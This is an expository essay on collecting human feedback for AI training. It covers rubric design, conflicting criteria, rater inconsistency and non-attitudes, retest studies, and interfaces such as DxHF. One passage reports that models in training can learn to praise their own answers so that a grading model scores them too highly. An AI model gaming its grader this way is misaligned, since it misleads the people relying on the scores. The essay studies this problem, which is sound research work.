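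Larger weights don't help when the value of one criterion depends on another. The full rubric for the prompt about polygyny in Senegal rewards well-supported economic advantages and penalises answers about another country. An answer with excellent evidence about the wrong country loses points for the country but keeps its points for the evidence, even though that evidence is useless to the person who asked. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises weighted sums for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist, and uses a graph to represent how the criteria depend on each other. CoVal's participants rated criteria one at a time, so their ratings can't show which dependencies they had in mind.

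### When people want opposite things

A rubric can contain incompatible criteria even if each person who rated them was perfectly consistent. In another CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full rubric rewards an answer both for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone.

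The average ratings can't show how deep this conflict is. Suppose eight people rate the moral objection 10 and the neutral tone −2, and eight others do the reverse. Both criteria then have a mean of 4, the same as if all 16 people had rated both 4. In the first case, an answer that states the objection and drops the neutral tone pleases half the people and annoys the rest, but in the second it mildly pleases everyone. A criterion that half the participants rate 10 and half rate −10 contributes nothing to the score, just like one that nobody cares about. The released data include each person's ratings, so researchers can tell these cases apart.

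The core rubrics avoid conflict by leaving out some criteria. The core rubric for the hiring prompt includes neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone. Two answers that differ only in these respects would get the same score, although participants might disagree strongly about which is better.

For the polygyny prompt, some participants wanted the answer to stick to the economic advantages the user had asked about, while others wanted it to discuss gender equality or the drawbacks for women. The core rubric requires a mention of gender equality and drops the request to stick to economics. Hitzig and colleagues say that core rubrics often reflect the dominant views among their participants. They recommend using CoVal to find the criteria that divide people and reporting results for different groups or weightings, because a single score always imposes some compromise.

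The selection didn't always remove conflicts between criteria either. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the core rubric, the model should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat got credit for both, although its answer left a blank for the family's belief and never said whether same-sex relationships were legitimate. The credit for affirming their legitimacy looks like a mistake, and more ratings from the public wouldn't prevent such mistakes.

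### Rubrics written before seeing the answers

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected criteria in the opposite order. Expert annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria from the user's request alone, without seeing any answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked. Two annotators worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer combined their lists, keeping only criteria that both supported and removing subjective ones.

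The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, with the better answer in each pair labelled. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two people judged 100 random pairs using the experts' rubrics and rubrics written by the language model Gemini. Gemini also judged the pairs with each set of rubrics. The table shows how often the people and Gemini picked the answer labelled as better.

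| Judge | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Sampling error can't explain the 31-point gap between the rubrics. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so it wrongly favours an answer that invents a rate of 3%.

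Seven language models judged 22 to 28 points more accurately with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they had written themselves. Zhang and colleagues also found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and that most of the criteria these methods produced matched none of the human ones.

The study didn't have people judge the pairs without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much the human-written rubrics helped them. Perhaps they would have been right 90% of the time anyway, and the model-written rubrics stopped them from using their own judgement. The study did test language models without a rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, was right 38.8% of the time without one, 57.8% with its own rubric and 84.9% with the human-written one.

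The 92% also doesn't mean that expert rubrics are better than CoVal's, which predicted a little over 60% of individual choices. RubricBench has one correct label for each pair, and its reviewers removed criteria on which the experts disagreed. CoVal deliberately uses prompts that divide people, so no single rubric could predict everyone's choices. A fairer comparison would test CoVal's rubrics against ones written by a language model, using the same prompts and rankings. Without it, we can't tell how much the public's criteria add to what a model could produce without them.

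Criteria written in advance can also miss qualities that people notice only when they see an answer that has or lacks them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that learn to praise themselves. An answer might state that its advice is the most relevant, which can lead the grading model to score it too highly, and few people would think to prohibit this beforehand. Rezaei and colleagues therefore had a language model compare pairs of answers during training and add criteria for differences that the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics.

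Those extra criteria came from a model, so they are not evidence of what people want. But the same procedure could work with people. Participants could write criteria from the prompt alone, then see two answers and add any criteria they had missed. Researchers would know which criteria people had before they saw any answers, and could test both sets of criteria on answers that no participant had seen while writing.

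## Telling confused respondents from inconsistent preferences

If a rater scores an answer 80 on Monday and 40 on Thursday, she may have changed her preference, misread the instructions on Monday, or never had an opinion about the answer. Developers need to know which, because rewriting a confusing question won't help someone who is torn between two answers.

### Five causes of an inconsistent answer

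| Cause | Example | Pattern in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task | A rater thinks 1 is the best score | Ratings contradict her own choices, even on easy pairs | Comprehension question before the task |
| Reading an attribute differently | The researcher uses "cautious" to mean asking before paying, but the rater thinks it means buying a refundable ticket | Answers repeat well but differ from other people's on particular items | Think-aloud interview |
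| No settled opinion | A rater gives the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Repeated answers vary widely, even from a careful rater | "No opinion" or "does not apply" option |
| Near-indifference | A user picks the careful assistant on Monday and the fast one on Thursday | Answers change mainly on close pairs | Repeats of both close and easy pairs |
| Inattention | A rater always clicks on the left-hand answer | Mistakes on easy items too, often made quickly | Catch items with an obvious answer |

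Someone who reads the rating scale backwards will give the same wrong score each time she rates the same answer, but when she compares two answers directly, she will choose the one she rated lower. Her ratings and choices will therefore be negatively correlated, whereas random clicking would produce a correlation near zero. A comprehension question such as "What score would you give an answer that ignores the request?" catches the mistake before it affects the data.

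Repeating questions also fails to reveal when a rater has her own definition of an attribute. A statistical test for differential item functioning can identify items that two groups score differently even though they score most other items alike. If one group scores messages of condolence much higher for helpfulness, its members may take "helpful" to include comfort, or they may like those messages more. An interviewer can find out which by asking raters to explain their scores as they give them. Hitzig and colleagues removed unclear criteria when they built CoVal, but people can interpret a criterion differently even when it seems clear to all of them.

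People without an opinion are easy to confuse with people who are nearly indifferent, since both change their answers. Suppose a user keeps changing her choice between two train-booking assistants, and the researcher makes one of them £5 cheaper. She should usually choose the cheaper one if she was nearly indifferent, but she may keep switching if she doesn't know how to compare them. A "no opinion" option also helps, though tired respondents can use it to avoid choosing.

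Like dominance checks, catch items identify careless raters, but two of them won't catch everyone. A rater who reads only a random half of the items has a 25% chance of reading both catch items and going undetected.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on some issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

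In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers train AI systems on non-attitudes too. They distinguish these from genuine preferences, constructed preferences and measurement artefacts. People form constructed preferences while answering, based on whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a PRISM participant gave 87 and later 54 to a model's non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. A score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's message is a measurement artefact.

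Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent pairs. The pairs also aren't independent. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which make three pairs.

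The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of what people could care about. They couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score for a greeting over another, so they labelled all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes without asking the participants. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data.

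Participants may also have scored answers relative to the others on the screen. Someone whose taste in greetings never changes might give "Hi there!" 100 beside a reply that makes no sense and 10 beside a friendlier greeting. Researchers could test this by checking whether a repeated answer's scores vary more when the answers shown beside it change than when they stay the same.

*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) explains how people's choices can depend on which other options are available, even when their preferences stay the same. In a hypothetical example, 70% of people choose a trip to Paris with free coffee and 30% choose a trip to London with free coffee. Adding a third option, the London trip without coffee, raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40%.

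In one model, people have fixed values but estimate them imperfectly, and also notice which options win on each attribute. For example, London with coffee clearly beats London without it, so seeing both raises people's estimate of London with coffee. This model predicted choices better than a Bradley–Terry model did, both between hotels and in a property task where each person made many choices. Preferences can therefore be stable even when the other options on offer affect people's choices, although the better fit doesn't prove that these people's preferences were stable.

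### Different wording, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues checked for contradictions in the harm ratings from PluriHarms, a dataset with 100 annotators. They also picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

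The researchers attribute such differences to constructed preferences, but PluriHarms does not repeat any request exactly. If people's scores for identical wording also differed by more than 30 points 12% of the time, rewording would account for only about 5 percentage points of the 16.7%. A study that repeats some requests exactly and rewords others could measure both how much scores vary for identical wording and how much rewording adds.

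The broader figures for PRISM are hard to reconcile. Among 683 pairs of ratings of very similar content, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. The paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. Since 80% of the differences were below 15, the rest would have to average nearly 59, but the 44 exact repeats averaged only 35. It's therefore better not to use these figures to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

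### Remedies, and whom they exclude

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build checks into their datasets by repeating some items after a delay, rewording others, changing the order of answers and asking several questions about the same value. What happens next depends on the diagnosis:

- exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight
- improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and interpret the existing answers with caution
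- fix the interface or screen annotators if there are measurement artefacts
- train on genuine preferences, and represent real disagreement between people

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's answers by her consistency. If the weight is the share of repeated answers that match, random answers count for too much. With two options, someone who chooses at random will match herself 50% of the time, so she would get more than half the weight of someone who is 90% consistent. A single weight per person also treats all her answers alike, although she may have firm views on medical advice and none on greetings. They suggest that developers could also review or exclude particular items.

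Filtering out inconsistent respondents can change whose values count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. If both halves rated the same number of requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

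The rating scale may explain part of this gap. Someone who rates almost every request between 90 and 100 cannot contradict herself by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Filtering would then favour people who consider almost everything harmful, whether or not they thought more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

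Many judgements of AI answers, however, are much easier than the political questions Converse studied. A user can prefer the right train time to the wrong one without a theory of value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences between answers of clearly different quality are probably stable, and worry mainly about unfamiliar or value-laden questions. The kidney studies support this distinction, since people rarely changed their answers on easy pairs but often did on controversial ones.

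The PRISM repeats don't test the distinction well. Of the 44 inconsistent pairs, 26 were about generic or factual content and only four were value-laden. These counts don't show that people are more consistent about values, because exact repeats occur mostly by accident, and "Hello" is much more likely to get the same reply twice than a question about abortion. To test the distinction better, researchers would need to choose the repeated questions in advance and include enough contested ones.

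### A retest after three days

Two studies from 2026 did plan their repeats, though both were small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one that used facts about them and one that did not. After three days, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
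| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If respondents were nearly indifferent between some options, their weak preferences would change more often than their strong ones, as happened here. But a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the 75 comparisons were independent. Because they came from only ten people, the evidence is weaker than that.

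A quarter of the strong preferences also changed. Some participants may have switched to "about the same", which counts as a change but is less of a contradiction than choosing the other answer. Some preferences may also have changed for good reasons. For example, one query was about a presentation due the next day, and advice on when to prepare for it might matter less three days later.

An agreement rate of 68% fits two very different explanations. If we ignore ties, participants may have a firm preference in a share s of comparisons and choose at random in the rest. The expected agreement is then

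s + (1 − s)/2,

which equals 68% when s is 0.36. Participants would have no preference in 64% of the comparisons. Alternatively, as Clayton and colleagues assume, they may have a preference in every comparison and sometimes report the opposite. An error rate of 20% gives the same agreement, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Political scientists had a similar dispute over Converse's surveys. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could explain much of the instability even if most people had opinions.

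Asking a third time doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that all three answers will match in 52% of cases. With four answers, a two–two split should occur in 24% of cases if people often choose at random, but in only 15% if they have preferences and make errors. To distinguish these explanations using choices alone, researchers therefore need at least four rounds and many more than ten people.

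### A retest of meaning, form and overall similarity

In the other retest, from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate how similar pairs of AI answers were, from 1 to 5. The annotators first gave each pair an overall rating. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately on meaning (the answers' content) and form (how the answers are written and laid out).

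In each round, every annotator saw three pairs twice, with the two answers swapped the second time and at least 12 other items in between. That gave 24 repeats for each kind of rating. The table also shows the agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating on the repeat | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
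| Agreement between annotators | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

No repeated rating changed by more than one point. The separate ratings were slightly more stable than the overall one, as supporters of decomposition would expect, but a difference of two or three answers could easily be due to chance. The annotators had also practised on the same pairs the day before.

Annotators repeated their own meaning ratings about as often as their form ratings, but they agreed with each other much less about meaning than about form. This could happen if each annotator had a consistent idea of what counts as the same meaning, but these ideas differed between annotators. One might treat two answers as similar if they give the same advice, while another might also expect the same examples.

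Alpha can exaggerate this difference, because it also falls when ratings cover a narrow range. Two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other almost equally often for meaning (81.5% of cases) and form (84.1%). Interviewing annotators about the pairs they disagreed on would show whether they defined meaning differently.

Inattention probably explains little here. Of the 48 ratings for the study's catch items, in which the two answers were identical, 46 were 5 and two were 4.

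Another check tested whether the annotators could judge form and meaning separately. Qiu and colleagues took three pairs of answers with quite different content and gave both answers in each pair the same features, such as headings, bullet points and similar openings. These pairs got average form ratings between 3.6 and 4.1, compared with 2.7 for ordinary pairs with low similarity. Their meaning ratings were no higher than those of the ordinary pairs, so the matching layout didn't make the content seem more alike. Three pairs is a small sample, but the annotators did better than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who reported extra factual errors in irrelevant answers. Written definitions and worked examples may have helped.

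These retests don't show whether preferences are less stable than judgements of similarity. One lasted three days and the other took place within a session, where people may have remembered their earlier ratings.

### Splitting answers into claims

Raters may also contradict themselves because long answers are hard to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that divides each answer into short claims, but the rater still gives one overall verdict.

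GPT-4 rewrites each sentence as one or more claims, each containing a single piece of information. For example, "He has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. Claims that seem less relevant to the user's question appear in lighter grey, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original text.

In the main study, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They chose the expected answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain, it improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. However, participants reported their certainty after each comparison, so the interface may have affected who was in this group.

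The extra time may be worth it. If three people using the ordinary display each had an independent 61.6% chance of choosing the expected answer, the majority would choose it 67% of the time. One person using DxHF does about as well, and the two extra people would probably need more than 18 seconds between them, since the study excluded anyone who took less than ten seconds per response.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which earlier crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, so a DxHF user who notices a mistake they missed counts as wrong. The study used only ten pairs of answers, so the result may not hold for other conversations.

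Shi and colleagues tested two of DxHF's features with another 36 people, who made three comparisons with each version. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. These percentages represent 72, 71 and 68 expected choices out of 108, so the differences could easily be due to chance. However, participants rated the full version as the most useful.

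A simulation with language models as raters also favoured DxHF, but the comparison may have been unfair. The simulated raters chose between answers using a formula like Bradley–Terry. The ordinary method gave each whole answer a score from 0 to 1, whereas the published formula for DxHF adds up the scores of an answer's claims, although the text calls the result an average. Suppose two answers score 0.7 and 0.5. At a rationality setting of 1, the simulated rater picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer instead has ten claims, all scoring 0.7 in one answer and 0.5 in the other, the totals are 7 and 5, and the rater picks the better one 88% of the time. The choice becomes much less random even though the claims in this example add no new information.

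DxHF could reduce confusion by making it easier for people to see where two answers differ, but it could also change what they base their verdicts on. Someone who would reject an answer for its condescending tone may not notice the tone in a list of claims, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the interface doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. They report that it brought people's choices closer to the consensus, but the shading could have caused this by directing everyone to the same claims. Repeating the comparisons in both interfaces would show whether DxHF also makes individuals more consistent, and asking people about the cases where their two verdicts differ would show which one they stand by.

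### More detailed feedback on images

Asking for more detail doesn't necessarily produce a better reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for a particular use, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. The researchers averaged these ratings into one overall score.

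They then trained one reward model to predict that score directly. Other models predicted up to 12 attributes and combined them in a weighted sum. Eight of the attributes described the image itself, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny. The other four concerned whether the objects, actions, descriptions and relations in the image matched the user's request.

The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better. It was also cheaper, because collecting scores for 12 attributes costs 12 times as much as collecting one overall rating, if every score costs the same.

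But the attribute scores came from other AI models, mainly one called PaLI, and not from people, so the result doesn't show that people give worse feedback when researchers ask them for detail. PaLI's scores for attributes such as funny or captivating may have been wrong, and the list of attributes may have left out something people cared about. The direct model could learn from any feature of an image that affected the ratings, while the others had to reduce the image to 12 scores first.

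Averaging over uses may also have hidden the value of the attributes. A user might want a photorealistic owl on a slide and a cartoon owl on a T-shirt. Her ratings are consistent, but photorealism raises one and lowers the other, so its average weight could be close to zero. Detailed feedback could help in a second experiment, where the researchers created the target scores themselves and knew which attributes mattered.

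### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer in the way a preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people's answers. They showed people the quantities that the model uses, trained them to follow it, or changed the wording of the question. All three brought answers closer to the chosen model. The researchers said they aimed to change how people express their preferences, not what they want.

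A user may be unsure what "Which is better?" means. Suppose she watches two clips of an assistant looking for train tickets. In the first, it saves her £10 but could have saved £30. In the second, it saves £5, the most it could have saved. The first clip is better if the question is about the result, and the second is better if it is about how well the assistant used its opportunities. A training algorithm that assumes one meaning will draw the wrong conclusions from her answer if she has the other in mind. Telling her which meaning to use clears up the question without changing how much she values money.

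The same training could also replace her preference. Suppose the assistant in the first clip also paid without asking, and she minds this a great deal. If the researchers teach her to compare only the savings, she will learn to leave out her objection. Her answers will fit the model better, but the model will wrongly show that she doesn't care about permission.

Consistency checks can't distinguish these two effects. A user who has learned a simple rule will give the same answers next week, form no cycles and never choose a dominated option, whether or not the rule reflects what she wants. Researchers who assign values to participants in an experiment can check whether training helps an algorithm recover those values, but they can't assign a real user's feelings about permission.

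Researchers could instead train a random half of users and let everyone use both assistants for a few weeks, with no mention of the rule. If training only helped users understand the question, trained users' answers in the experiment should predict which assistant they keep at least as well as untrained users' answers do. If trained users ignored permission in their answers but later drop the assistant that pays without asking, the training changed their answers without changing what they wanted.
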